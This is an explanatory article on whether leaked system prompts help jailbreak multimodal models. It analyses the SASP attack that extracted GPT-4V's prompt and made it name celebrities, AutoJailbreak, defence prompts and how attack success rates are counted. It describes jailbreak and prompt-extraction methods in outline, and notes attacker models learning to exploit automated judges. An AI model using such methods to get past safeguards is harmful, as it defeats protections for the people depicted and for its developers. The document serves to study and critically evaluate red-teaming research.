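# Leaked system prompts as an aid to jailbreaking multimodal models, and whether defence prompts work

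## System prompts, jailbreaks and how success is measured

A system prompt is text that a developer places before a user's conversation with a language model. It usually sets the model's role (for example, a travel assistant), the subjects to avoid, the tools the model may call and the tone of its replies. Users normally don't see it. Multimodal models, which take images or audio as well as text, use system prompts the same way text-only models do.

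Attackers may try to make a multimodal model disclose its system prompt, or they may try to jailbreak it, which means getting it to produce what its safety rules forbid. Researchers who experimented in 2023 on GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted images, claimed that a leaked system prompt could be used to create jailbreaks and, if rewritten, to defend against them.

### How the input reaches the model

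A multimodal model turns every input into vectors of numbers before it does anything else. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe the process in three steps. An encoder E for each type of input converts the raw input X into a representation. A fusion function combines the representations, in the simplest designs by joining them end to end. A decoder g then produces the output Y:

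Y = g( fuse( E₁(X₁), …, Eₙ(Xₙ) ) )

No term in this expression records who supplied an input. The developer's system prompt and the user's question are both text, so they pass through the same encoder and end up in the same sequence as the user's picture. Only role labels distinguish them. These markers surround the system prompt, the user's input, the model's earlier replies and any tool output.

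*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) stresses that these labels are conventions and do not enforce any separation between the parts. A model respects them only as far as its training taught it to. In the intended ranking, called the instruction hierarchy, a system instruction outranks a user's instruction, which outranks anything in a web page or document. Wallace and colleagues formalised the idea in 2024. According to Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, they found that models often gave a developer's text no more priority than a stranger's, and that training on conflicting instructions made models more robust but not safe against attacks the training had not anticipated.

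The hierarchy matters only when instructions clash. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar, 2026) calls a case aligned if the model can satisfy the user without breaking the system instruction, and conflicting if it can't. For example, if the system prompt demands exactly three paragraphs and the user wants one sentence, the case is conflicting and the correct reply has three paragraphs.

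Images complicate this because they can contain text, which has no label of its own. Sansoterra and colleagues treat that text as part of the user's input and state this rule in the system prompt. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tested six models without such a rule, giving them two incompatible instructions, one typed and one inside an image, with identical framing and no system prompt. Every model could follow either kind of instruction almost perfectly when it came alone. When the two clashed, the models followed the typed instruction between 2 times (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 300 times (Kimi-K2.6) as often as the one in the image. The input gave neither instruction priority, so the preference must come from how developers built and trained the models.

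### Extraction, injection and jailbreaking

Prompt extraction means getting a model to disclose its system prompt, word for word or in substance. For example, a supermarket's recipe assistant might have a hidden instruction to recommend the shop's own brand of flour. A user who gets the assistant to repeat that instruction has extracted part of its prompt.

Prompt injection means replacing the developer's task with a different one, which may be harmless. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues give the example of a user who gets a model to write a cheesecake recipe when its system prompt tells it to summarise a book.

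A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety rules forbid. If a model's rules forbid all help with opening locks, for example, a harmless jailbreak would be a message from a cyclist who has lost her key that persuades the model to help her unlock her own bicycle.

Researchers disagree about whether jailbreaking or prompt injection is the broader category. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues class jailbreaking as the subset of prompt injection that aims at harmful output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) treats jailbreaking in chat as the broader category, since only some jailbreaks impersonate a more privileged role. Under either definition, a leak and a jailbreak can each happen without the other. Leaking the supermarket's instruction about flour harms nobody, and the cyclist did not need to read the rule about locks. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues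 tested whether models would reveal a random code hidden in the system prompt. They note that a disclosed code shows that a model followed a user's request over its system instruction at least once, but is not evidence that the model will also produce harmful content.

### Why a leaked prompt might help, and why a defence prompt might

A leaked system prompt might help an attacker jailbreak a model, partly because it lists rules and often their exceptions, which the attacker would otherwise have to discover by trial and error. (Some developers also put passwords in system prompts, against the advice of the security organisation OWASP.) But many refusals come from safety training or separate filters, which the prompt may not mention.

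The other reason is that a leaked prompt shows the style of authoritative text for that particular model, and Ye and colleagues have evidence that the authority a model gives a text depends partly on its style. They built classifiers, called role probes, that use a model's internal state to identify which role it assigns to a passage. They trained the probes on identical web passages under different role labels, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the label. They then tested the probes on an ordinary conversation about gardening that was labelled entirely as user input. For passages in the style of a more trusted role, the probes still gave that role an average probability of 85%, and the user role only 2%.

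The same role confusion correlates with attack success. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent send out private data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most. Another of their experiments isolated style as the cause. Attacks that imitated a trusted role succeeded 61% of the time, but 10% of the time after another model reworded them to remove the imitation while keeping the argument.

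That is good evidence that style matters, but these attacks imitated a role other than the system role, so extending the result to leaked system prompts is an inference. It also doesn't show whether the leak itself helps, since system prompts resemble one another and an attacker could write a plausible imitation without seeing the real one. Showing that the leak helps would require comparing attacks built on the genuine prompt with attacks built on an invented one.

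A defence prompt is text added to the system prompt or the user's input to make the model refuse forbidden requests. As in the argument about style, if training has taught a model to give system text more weight, a refusal rule in the system prompt should outrank whatever the user writes. The safety prompt of Sansoterra and colleagues takes this approach. It instructs the model to give system instructions precedence, treat writing in an image as user input, and apply the safety rules to the decoded meaning of a request. The weakness of this defence is that it relies on the model's learned ranking of system text above user text, which the attacker is trying to upset.

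### Counting successes

Most studies report an attack success rate (ASR), the number of successful attacks divided by the number of chances the attacker had. Experimenters have a lot of freedom in how they count both.

The attack success rate (ASR) depends on what counts as a success. For example, a model might refuse 60 of 100 forbidden questions and answer the other 40. If 25 of those answers are correct, and 10 of the correct ones would help someone do harm, the ASR is 40% counting any answer, 25% counting only correct answers and 10% counting only harmful ones. Sansoterra and colleagues use a strict criterion. An external model grades each response from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and only a 5 counts as a successful attack, so a response graded 4 may contain a good deal of harmful material and still count as a successful defence. For extraction, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues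 could use a criterion that needs no judgement. The response must contain the exact 16-character code, so a made-up code does not count as a leak.

ASR also depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per question. If an attacker tries 20 questions five times each and succeeds 10 times, the ASR per attempt is 10%. The ASR per question could be 10%, if all the successes were on the same two questions, or 50%, if they were on ten different ones.

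Excluding items also changes the result. One benchmark that Sansoterra and colleagues used requires the model to decode an obscured request before it can answer. Their larger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, failed to decode 21% of the items when untreated. The main ASR reasonably excludes such failures, because refusing a request the model never understood is no sign of safety. Calculated this way, the ASR was 24.3% for the untreated model and 15.3% after training on both text and images, with the safety prompt in place. But the trained model failed to decode only 4.8% of the items. Including all items lowers the two figures to roughly 19.2% and 14.6%, which cuts the improvement from 9 points to under 5. Both calculations are valid, but a reader needs to know whether an ASR covers all items or only those the model decoded.

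FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, counts attacks instead of requests. For the leaderboard it announced in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), an attack is a universal jailbreak only if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as cybersecurity. An attack that worked on 70% of them would not qualify, although a study that counted requests would report a 70% success rate.

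The number of tries probably causes the most confusion. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then all k tries fail with probability (1−p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1−p)^k

If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success (p), the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, in ten attempts and about 92% in fifty. A model that resists 19 attempts in 20 is therefore likely to fail against a script that makes dozens of attempts.

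Published figures mix these conventions, sometimes on the same site. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, reports misuse as the chance that a single attempt breaks the model, such as 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon on requests about biological weapons. For prompt injection, it counts a model as compromised if any of up to 15 attacks works. Those rates run from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. If the 15 attacks were independent and equally strong, 94.3% would correspond to about 17% for a single attack.

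Real tries are rarely independent, though. Sansoterra and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-8B three times on each item and counted a success if any response scored 5. The table compares their results with the formula's predictions from the single-try rate.

| Attack on Qwen3-VL-8B | One try | Three tries, formula | Three tries, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request split between image and text, no safety prompt | 13.2% | 34.6% | 38.6% |
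| Request split between image and text, safety prompt added | 11.4% | 30.4% | 20.4% |
| Request written in the image, no safety prompt | 4.2% | 12.1% | 4.4% |

In the bottom row, repeated attempts gained the attacker almost nothing, presumably because the same few items succeeded each time. When items differ in difficulty like this, the formula gives an upper limit. The 38.6% observed in the top row exceeds that limit, so chance or some difference between the runs must account for part of it.

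The comparison of the top two rows matters more for defence prompts. The same safety prompt, tested on the same model and benchmark, barely lowered the attacker's success rate when measured over one try (13.2% to 11.4%), but cut it almost in half when measured over three (38.6% to 20.4%).

### How serious, as opposed to how often

An ASR gives the frequency of success and leaves out what the attacker gains by it. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released a Jailbreak Rating Framework to fill that gap for cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3:

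- Capability gain: how much the jailbroken model adds to what an attacker could already do with other models and tools.
- Capability scope: how many kinds of cyberattack the jailbreak unlocks.
- Ease of deployment: how little skill and steering it needs.
- Ease of discovery: how easily someone else could find it.

The scores for capability gain and scope measure severity, and the scores for deployment and discovery measure likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain affects the rating most. A jailbreak that only gives attackers what they can already buy on the black market scores 0 for capability gain, however reliably it works. Because the baseline rises as models and tools improve, the same jailbreak could score lower in 2028 than in 2026.

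The framework is provisional. The Forum has asked for comments on Version 1.0 until 21 December 2026, Kumari reports in *Explained*, and it advises against relying on the scale before then. Anthropic published an early draft of a similar scale in mid-2026. If leaked system prompts help attackers at all, the effect would probably appear under ease of discovery, since the leak would save them some searching. An ASR measured after the attack has been found would not show it.

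### Comparing with and without

Determining whether a leak or a defence prompt made a difference requires a comparison in which everything else stays fixed, not just a success rate. The benchmarking consortium MLCommons includes such a comparison in its AILuminate Jailbreak benchmark, which covers text attacks and attacks that combine text with an image. Its main measure, the Resilience Gap, is the drop in a system's safety performance under attack. All 39 models tested performed worse under attack than without it.

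Comparisons of defence prompts also have to include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless. To catch over-refusal, Sansoterra and colleagues report how often their models complete benign tasks, where their benchmarks include them. A defence prompt may even make a model less safe. On the benchmark with obscured requests, ASR on the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B rose from 11.2% to 21.6% with the same safety prompt that helped Qwen3-VL-8B. Decoding failures fell from 3.6% to 1.0%, which is too little to explain the rise.

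Evaluating the claims from the GPT-4V experiment therefore requires answering two questions. Does an attacker who holds the leaked system prompt succeed more often than one who doesn't, given the same model, success criterion and number of tries? Does adding a defence prompt make attacks succeed less often without making the model refuse harmless requests?

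## How GPT-4V's leaked prompt was turned into jailbreaks in 2023

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking GPT-4V via Self-Adversarial Attacks with System Prompts*, extracted GPT-4V's system prompt, had a copy of the model turn it into jailbreaks, and then improved the jailbreaks by hand. The forbidden task was naming celebrities in photographs. GPT-4V named nobody when asked directly, but gave a name for 99% of the photographs when given the hand-improved jailbreaks.

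The researchers, at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China and Lehigh University in the United States, call the automated part of the attack SASP, for Self-Adversarial Attack via System Prompt. They could only send the model text and images and read its replies. They finished before 20 October 2023, so their figures describe an early version of a product that OpenAI has since replaced several times. The same paper tests defence prompts, but on a different model, LLaVA-1.5.

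### Extracting the prompt

When a user asked GPT-4V directly for its system prompt, it usually declined or answered that it had no such information. By trial and error, Wu and colleagues found a more effective text, which they sent with a random image. They report that this worked 72% of the time. The image seemed necessary, because without one the model appeared to have no access to the complete system prompt. The researchers attributed this to multimodal factors they could not identify.

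Another possible explanation is that the image caused OpenAI's software to insert the text the attackers were after, without weakening GPT-4V's defences. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *How to get rid of the "I'm sorry, I can't help with identifying people in images" from gpt-4o response*, a developer complained that the later model GPT-4o refused whenever any part of a person appeared in a picture, even if nobody had asked who it was. One reply blamed about 260 tokens (perhaps 200 words) of prohibitions that OpenAI supposedly adds to the system message when a request includes an image. The claim is unverified, and GPT-4V may have worked differently.

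It is also unclear whose system prompt leaked. Wu and colleagues write about attacks through OpenAI's API, where developers normally supply the system prompt. But according to Roboflow's *GPT-4 with Vision*, OpenAI announced image input for ChatGPT on 25 September 2023 and API access only on 6 November, more than two weeks after the experiments ended. Unless OpenAI had given the researchers early access as testers, they probably attacked ChatGPT and extracted the prompt OpenAI had written for it. That prompt is separate from the model, so OpenAI could change it at any time, and another company's application built on GPT-4V would have had a different one.

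The 72% figure is hard to interpret. Calculating an extraction rate requires the true prompt, or at least a rule for recognising it. Wu and colleagues did not have the prompt, and they give neither a rule nor the number of attempts. This matters because a language model can easily make up plausible hidden instructions. Planting a code in the system prompt, as Zoppi Serpa and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but only someone who controls the prompt can do it.

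An outsider can still look for indirect evidence. If fresh conversations produce the same long text word for word, the model is unlikely to be making it up afresh each time. A match with a prompt that someone else extracted by a different method would be stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues cite a public GitHub page about system prompts that they could have used for comparison, but they report no comparison. They call 72% a significant improvement on earlier extraction studies, but this means little because the studies don't share a success criterion.

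The accuracy of the leak may not have mattered much for the jailbreaks. Wu and colleagues found that a paraphrase of the system prompt could also get past the model's limits, and they suggest that an attacker may only need to understand what the prompt means. The attack could therefore work with an imperfect extraction, and perhaps with a good guess and no leak at all. OpenAI had published much of what an attacker would need for such a guess. Its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), dated the same day as the announcement, states that the model refused to identify people, to infer sensitive traits such as age or race, and to draw conclusions about a person that the picture didn't support.

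### The loop

SASP uses the model in two separate roles. The red-teaming model writes attacks, and the target model receives them. A run goes as follows:

1. The red-teaming model receives the leaked system prompt and analyses it for weaknesses.
2. It produces a candidate jailbreak based on that analysis.
3. The target model receives the candidate and replies.
4. If the reply breaks the rule, the run has succeeded. If not, the red-teaming model receives the reply and produces a revised candidate.

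The run ends when a candidate works or after a set number of steps. Wu and colleagues set the limit at two, so the red-teaming model had one chance to learn from a failure.

Wu and colleagues had three reasons for making the model attack itself. They expected a model to be easier to manipulate with its own system prompt than with ordinary user text, to understand its own safety training better than another model's, and to get past content filters more often with text resembling the system prompt. The evidence from Ye and colleagues that models respond to the style of authoritative text makes the first reason more plausible. But Wu and colleagues never had a different model write the attacks, so their results can't show that self-attack has any advantage. They also name GPT-4 as the model that wrote the attacks in the abstract, but GPT-4V in the description of the method. The difference may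 be small, since OpenAI describes GPT-4 as the technology behind GPT-4V's visual abilities.

### Naming a hundred celebrities

OpenAI had trained GPT-4V to refuse to identify people in photographs, even if they were famous. In OpenAI's internal tests, the model refused more than 98% of such requests, and its rate of correct identification fell to 0%. The test photographs showed celebrities, politicians and employees, who represented people who weren't public figures.

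Wu and colleagues randomly selected 100 photographs from two public collections of celebrity faces, including CelebA, which OpenAI had also used. They chose celebrities because GPT-4V had probably been trained on images of them. This was sensible for a jailbreak test, because a model that hadn't been trained on the faces would fail to name them even if the attack worked, and so could wrongly appear safe.

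Each reply fell into one of four groups: the correct name, a wrong name, a plain refusal, or something else. The attack success rate (ASR) counts any real person's name, right or wrong, while the recognition rate counts only correct names. The refusal rate counts replies in which the model declined and added nothing further. ASR and the refusal rate need not add up to 100%, because some replies fall into the "something else" group.

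The researchers sent the model four kinds of request: a direct request that only asked who the person was, a baseline attack that added two standard techniques from earlier jailbreak research, the jailbreaks from SASP, and the same jailbreaks after manual changes. They wrote or generated the attacks in English and then translated them into Chinese and Thai.

| Request | Language | Any real name (ASR) | Correct name | Refusal |
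| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct request | All three | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Baseline attack | All three | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| SASP | English | 59% | 52% | 36% |
| SASP | Chinese | 5% | 0% | 95% |
| SASP | Thai | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| SASP with manual changes | English | 99% | 95% | 0% |
| SASP with manual changes | Chinese | 82% | 65% | 7% |
| SASP with manual changes | Thai | 54% | 31% | 16% |

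The zeros in the top two rows confirm that the refusal was in place when the experiment began and that two well-known techniques could not break it on their own. The statistics give no reason to doubt that some change in the request then made GPT-4V name people it had refused to name.

The seriousness of the breach depends on whether a wrong name counts. This matters little in English, where SASP got a name 59% of the time and the correct name 52% of the time. In Chinese, SASP got a name 5% of the time, and all of those names were wrong. In Thai, counting only correct names would lower the success rate of the manually changed jailbreaks from 54% to 31%. A wrong name still breaks the model's rule, and it can do another kind of harm, to the person named. OpenAI knew of this risk before the release. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* reported in July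 2023 that Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at the company, had warned that the model might correctly recognise someone as a chief executive but give the wrong name.

SASP may have failed in Chinese and Thai because the model depended on the exact English wording, which would fit the theory that a jailbreak works by resembling the (presumably English) system prompt. The translations may also have been poor. Either way, the 5% and 0% results measure how well English jailbreaks work after translation. Wu and colleagues don't report running the loop in Chinese or Thai, which would have let the red-teaming model respond to failures in that language.

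The percentages are also imprecise. With 100 photographs, a result of 59% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, even if each photograph counts as an independent test. The tests probably weren't independent, because the same jailbreaks were used with many photographs and some photographs may have shown the same celebrity. The researchers don't say how many different celebrities there were, or whether the loop developed its jailbreaks on separate photographs from the 100 used for scoring.

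Some figures differ within the paper. The average ASR of the jailbreaks from SASP is 59% in the main results but 63% in a later analysis. The final ASR is 99% in the results but 98.7% in the abstract, which is impossible for 100 photographs tested once each, so the researchers may have averaged several rounds. These differences are too small to change the conclusion, but they suggest that the numbers come from more than one batch of tests.

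### How often the loop found a jailbreak

The 59% seems to be the success rate of the jailbreaks that the loop produced, not the chance that SASP works. Most runs produced no jailbreak. After one step, 12% of runs had produced a working one. For two steps, Wu and colleagues give 27% in one passage and 39% in another.

They take the increase as a sign that feedback is important. But a second try would have raised the total even if the red-teaming model had learned nothing from the first. Two independent tries at 12% each would succeed at least once 22.6% of the time.

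How much the red-teaming model gains from seeing the target's reply depends heavily on whether the total success rate after two steps is 27% or 39%. Of every 100 runs, 88 fail at the first step. If the total is 27%, then 15 of those 88 succeed at the second step, a rate of 17%, which is only slightly better than the first step's 12%. If the total is 39%, then 27 of the 88 succeed, a rate of 31%, and seeing the reply makes the model more than twice as effective.

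The discrepancy may come from adding 12 and 27 to get 39. If 12% of runs succeeded at the first step and another 27% at the second, 39% would be the correct total. But 27% could already have been the total, with the first step added again by mistake. The arithmetic fits both explanations, but the second seems more likely because Wu and colleagues write that the rate rises to 27% when they allow two iterations.

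Even with the right figure, interpreting the result would require the number of runs, which the paper doesn't give. An experimenter would need roughly 700 runs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 27% from the 22.6% expected without feedback, at the usual 5% significance level. A true rate of 39% would require only about 60 runs. The lower figure would therefore be weak evidence for feedback unless the experiment was far larger than anything in the paper suggests.

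If 27% of runs of the loop find a jailbreak, and a jailbreak then works on 63% of photographs, a single run followed by a single photograph succeeds about 17% of the time. If 39% of runs find one, the figure is about 25%. But an attacker can repeat the loop until it finds a working jailbreak, which takes three or four runs on average at these rates, and then reuse that jailbreak on any number of photographs until OpenAI blocks it. For a patient attacker, the success rate per photograph therefore matters more, and the loop's low success rate is only a small obstacle.

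Wu and colleagues don't specify how often a candidate prompt had to work to count as a jailbreak. A prompt that named the person in one photograph is a much weaker result than one that worked on ten in a row.

### What the leak contributed

The difference between the baseline's 0% and SASP's 59% may not be due to the leaked prompt, because the two attacks also differed in other ways. The researchers sent the baseline text unchanged. A model wrote SASP's jailbreaks and revised some of them after a refusal, and the loop discarded candidates that didn't work. Any of these differences could have raised the success rate without a leak.

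Wu and colleagues addressed most of these differences by repeating the loop without giving the red-teaming model the leaked system prompt. The model found no working jailbreak within two steps. This ablation (an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributes) is the paper's most important evidence that leaks help.

Its strength depends on the number of runs, which is again missing. Zero successes in n runs does not mean that the true rate is zero. The highest rate p that remains compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which

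(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 20 runs this gives p ≈ 14%, for 10 runs about 26%, and for 100 runs about 3%. With only 10 runs, the loop without the leak could have been almost as good as the loop with it, which had a 27% success rate. With 20 runs, the leak would have at least roughly doubled the success rate, and with 100 it would have increased it at least about ninefold. These comparisons treat the 27% as exact, which it isn't. A real effect seems likely, since zero successes would be improbable by chance unless the experiment was very small. But the result doesn't show that the leak was necessary, especially with a limit of two steps, because a red-teaming model without the leaked prompt might just need more attempts.

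The ablation also compares the leaked prompt with nothing in its place. Without the prompt, the red-teaming model lost the wording of the rules, a long sample of how OpenAI addressed GPT-4V, and perhaps its only detailed description of what the target would refuse. An attacker without a leak could still supply the relevant pages of OpenAI's system card or an invented system prompt with a rule against naming people. Wu and colleagues don't report testing either.

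Another problem with the 99% figure is that a person changed the jailbreaks before that test. Wu and colleagues added techniques from earlier research, guided in part by GPT-4's analysis. They describe combining four techniques in their method but list three in their results, two of which made up the baseline attack. The table shows which combinations they tested in English.

| Attack | Leaked prompt | Added techniques | ASR |
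| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct request | No | None | 0% |
| Baseline attack | No | Two | 0% |
| SASP | Yes | None | 59% |
| SASP with manual changes | Yes | Three or four | 99% |
| Not tested | No | Three or four | Unknown |

Only the bottom row would show whether the 99% has anything to do with the leak. The baseline can't replace it because the baseline lacks the remaining one or two techniques, which may explain the 99%, and because no one adapted it after it failed.

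The results in the other languages give some reason to suspect that the high success rates came from the manual changes rather than the leaked prompt. In Thai, SASP alone got no names, and the manual changes raised the rate to 54%. In Chinese, they raised it from 5% to 82%. The changes may have worked only in combination with something from the leaked prompt, but they may equally have reached those rates without it, and no result in the paper rules that out. The 59% in English can reasonably be credited to SASP itself, but the estimate of how much of that came from the leak rests on an ablation of unknown size.

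### Why one privacy task may not generalise

The attack half of the paper uses only one forbidden task, naming a person from a photograph of their face. The task is easy to score because the answer is a word or two, the photograph comes with the correct name, and no one has to judge how harmful a reply is. The researchers could also publish their results without publishing anything dangerous.

But those conveniences make it an unusual jailbreak. The model can already produce the answer, so the attack only has to stop it from refusing. An attacker who wants instructions for a crime needs a long, correct answer, and a model can start to comply and still produce something useless.

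Naming the actor in a publicity photograph is harmless in most settings, and OpenAI itself was unsure about the rule against identifying people. In the GPT-4V system card, it left open whether models should be allowed to identify public figures such as Alan Turing. It also described a trial with Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for blind people, in which users asked about the faces of people they met or saw in photographs. OpenAI planned to let the tool describe faces without naming anyone, and hoped to find a way to let blind users identify people in future. Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* gives a legal reason for the caution, which is that some jurisdictions require consent for the use of biometric data.

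A rule against naming people in photos can't depend only on the content of the answer, since the same name would be fine in reply to a question about who starred in a film. The model has to apply a policy about how it got the name. If OpenAI spelled out that policy in the system prompt, a leak would reveal most of what an attacker had to get around. A leak is less likely to reveal that much about the defences against other kinds of request. For illicit advice, OpenAI trained GPT-4V on a set of harmful requests that mixed text and images, after which it refused 97.2% of such requests in internal tests. Knowing the system prompt would not disable this training, the separate classifiers OpenAI ran on text, or the text-recognition tool it used to check writing inside images.

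The attacker gained little in this case. Agarwal said that GPT-4 could recognise public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page, but did not match faces against photographs from across the internet, as the face-search companies Clearview AI and PimEyes do. Other tools could already identify most of the people it could expose. When Google's chatbot Bard was refusing to comment on any picture of a person, Google's own visual search, Lens, correctly identified a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The experiment is therefore some evidence of whether GPT-4V's rules would hold, but it shows very little about how much harm could follow if they failed.

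### How models treat faces now

In mid-2023 the large chatbots broadly shared this rule. Bard deleted pictures of people, and Microsoft's Bing Chat told users that it would blur them. Developers' policies have since diverged, and in 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash readily named public figures. Claude still refuses to name anyone in an image, according to Anthropic's current guide for developers, *Vision*. Amazon's Nova models also refuse, according to AWS's *Image understanding limitations*. However, in *Contextual Identity Laundering*, an informal 2026 test with a handful of photographs, Claude Opus 4.6 mostly refused to recognise faces but could still arrive at a name from other clues in a picture.

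OpenAI continued to train its models to refuse, and for a time it published results for attacks as well as ordinary requests. In the April 2025 system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported that both models and the older o1 scored perfectly on ordinary requests to identify a person. On adversarial requests, o3 scored 0.95, o4-mini 0.88 and o1 0.77. If these are shares of safe replies, as in the rest of the card, the attacks succeeded 5%, 12% and 23% of the time, respectively.

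These figures are not comparable with GPT-4V's 59% or 99%. Wu and colleagues developed their attack against the model they then tested it on. OpenAI doesn't describe its adversarial requests, and if it used a fixed set, those requests could not be adapted to o3. GPT-4V also scored 100% against the baseline attack, a fixed text, but SASP still succeeded against it. The 2025 results show the same gap between ordinary and adversarial requests. A model can refuse every plain question about a face and still, like o1, comply with nearly a quarter of the adversarial ones.

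Later OpenAI system cards are less informative on this point. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) introduced a set of image tests covering hate, extremism, illicit activity, attack planning, self-harm and erotic content, but not the identification of people. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used the same set without illicit activity and attack planning, which other tests covered. It used these image tests again in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), where Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests measure replies to forbidden requests that combine text and images, so a good score doesn't show whether an attacker with Astra's system prompt could get it to identify someone from their face.

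## Models that red-team themselves and each other

SASP uses the same loop as many other automated attacks. An attacker model proposes a prompt, the target model replies, a judge scores the reply, and the attacker uses the score to write its next prompt. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran four attacks built from these parts on more than 600 attacker-target pairs in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*.

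### What the attacker, the target and the judge need

Safety training usually makes a model refuse to take part in red-teaming, so Panfilov and colleagues removed that training from 22 models before using them as attackers. Attackers with their safety training intact behave less predictably. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) tested four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, as attackers against nine target models. One of the four, Qwen3 235B, often told the target what it was planning, or misread its task and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Another, DeepSeek-R1, sometimes withdrew once it recognised that it had succeeded. A low ASR can therefore result from a poor attacker as well as from a strong target.

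The target must refuse the plain request for the attack to have anything to overcome. Hagendorff and colleagues checked this by sending their 70 harmful requests directly. The most compliant target, DeepSeek-V3, gave replies with the maximum harm score to only 4.3% of them.

Most of the measurement errors probably come from the judge, whose scores guide the attacker during the loop and determine the attack success rate reported at the end. If one judge does both, the loop will select prompts that it wrongly scores as successes along with prompts that break the target, and the reported rate will count both. Panfilov and colleagues avoided this by using the attacker model as the judge inside the loop and a separate judge, known to agree well with human judgments, for the final count.

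A judge that mistakes harmless replies for harmful ones inflates the measured attack success rate more when each request gets more tries. Panfilov and colleagues count a request as answered if any of up to 25 replies is judged harmful. If a judge wrongly marked 2% of harmless replies as harmful, and its errors were independent, a perfectly safe target would appear to fail on about 40% of requests (1 − 0.98²⁵).

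The rule for combining judges' scores also matters. *Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attack in Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Das, Jawad and colleagues, 2026) had two models score each reply from 1 to 5, kept the higher score, and counted 4 or more as a success. If each judge independently gave 10% of safe replies a 4 or more, this rule would wrongly count about 19% of safe replies as successes. Requiring both judges to agree would reduce this to about 1%. Taking the higher score makes more sense in the filter that Das and colleagues propose as a defence, where wrongly blocking a safe reply does less harm than missing a harmful one.

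Hagendorff and colleagues were stricter. They averaged three judges' scores and counted only the maximum of 5, which they reserved for guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow. The judges' scores correlated well (an intraclass correlation of 0.88), but their agreement was only moderate by Cohen's kappa (0.52). The results for one target, Claude 4 Sonnet, suggest that false alarms were rare. It replied about 40 times per request, ten times to each attacker, and only 2 of the 70 requests ever got a 5. If the judges had wrongly given a 5 to 1% of replies, about 23 requests would have got at least one.

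An attacker trained on the judge's scores will also learn to exploit the judge. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that attacker models at OpenAI learned to send ambiguous requests that made an automatic check report a violation. For jailbreaks, the researchers reject an attack before scoring if it already contains the forbidden content and only asks the target to rework it, or if it doesn't resemble a plausible conversation with a user.

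### AutoJailbreak: the same task without the leak

*Can Large Language Models Automatically Jailbreak GPT-4V?* (2024), by Wu, Huang and colleagues, returns to GPT-4V and celebrity faces. Five of its six authors also wrote the SASP paper. It describes AutoJailbreak, in which GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 writes the attacks. Neither the starting prompts nor the instruction given to GPT-4 used GPT-4V's leaked system prompt. The instruction described the goal and added some general advice.

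The search went as follows:

1. GPT-4 wrote 1,200 candidate prompts, and the researchers tried each one once. Only 54 worked.
2. They tried each of the 54 another 64 times. Three got the correct name more than 70% of the time, and these became the starting pool.
3. In each later round, the attacker model saw examples from earlier stages and wrote 100 new candidates. In the most effective version, it saw one weak prompt and one strong prompt and had to write a stronger one.
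4. The researchers tested each candidate on up to 16 photographs, and stopped early if the first five failed. Candidates that reached 70% joined the pool.

Stopping after five failures in a row saves money and discards few good prompts. A prompt that works 70% of the time has a 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, chance of failing five times in a row. Many mediocre prompts are lost, however, because one that works 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing all five attempts and being counted as a complete failure.

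The first two steps show that a single success proves little, since 51 of the 54 prompts that worked once turned out to be unreliable. SASP's threshold for success is unknown, so some of its jailbreaks may have been just as unreliable.

The attacker did much better when it was shown examples with their scores. When GPT-4 wrote prompts without examples, 3 in 1,200 (0.25%) passed the 70% mark. With one weak and one strong example, 8.6% did. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first stage tried each prompt once, discarded the failures and tested the rest more thoroughly, but those differences are unlikely to explain a 34-fold increase. This is better evidence that feedback helps than SASP's two-step loop provided.

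AutoJailbreak's reported attack success rate of 95.3% comes from the best prompt in its pool, which succeeded in 61 of 64 tests on photographs of American celebrities. Sampling error alone makes any rate from about 87% to 98% plausible, and the true rate is probably towards the lower end because the researchers chose the prompt with the highest score. The averages for 50 prompts drawn at random from the pool are more informative. These tests varied the celebrities' nationality, with 17 people in each group, although the paper's introduction mentions three languages.

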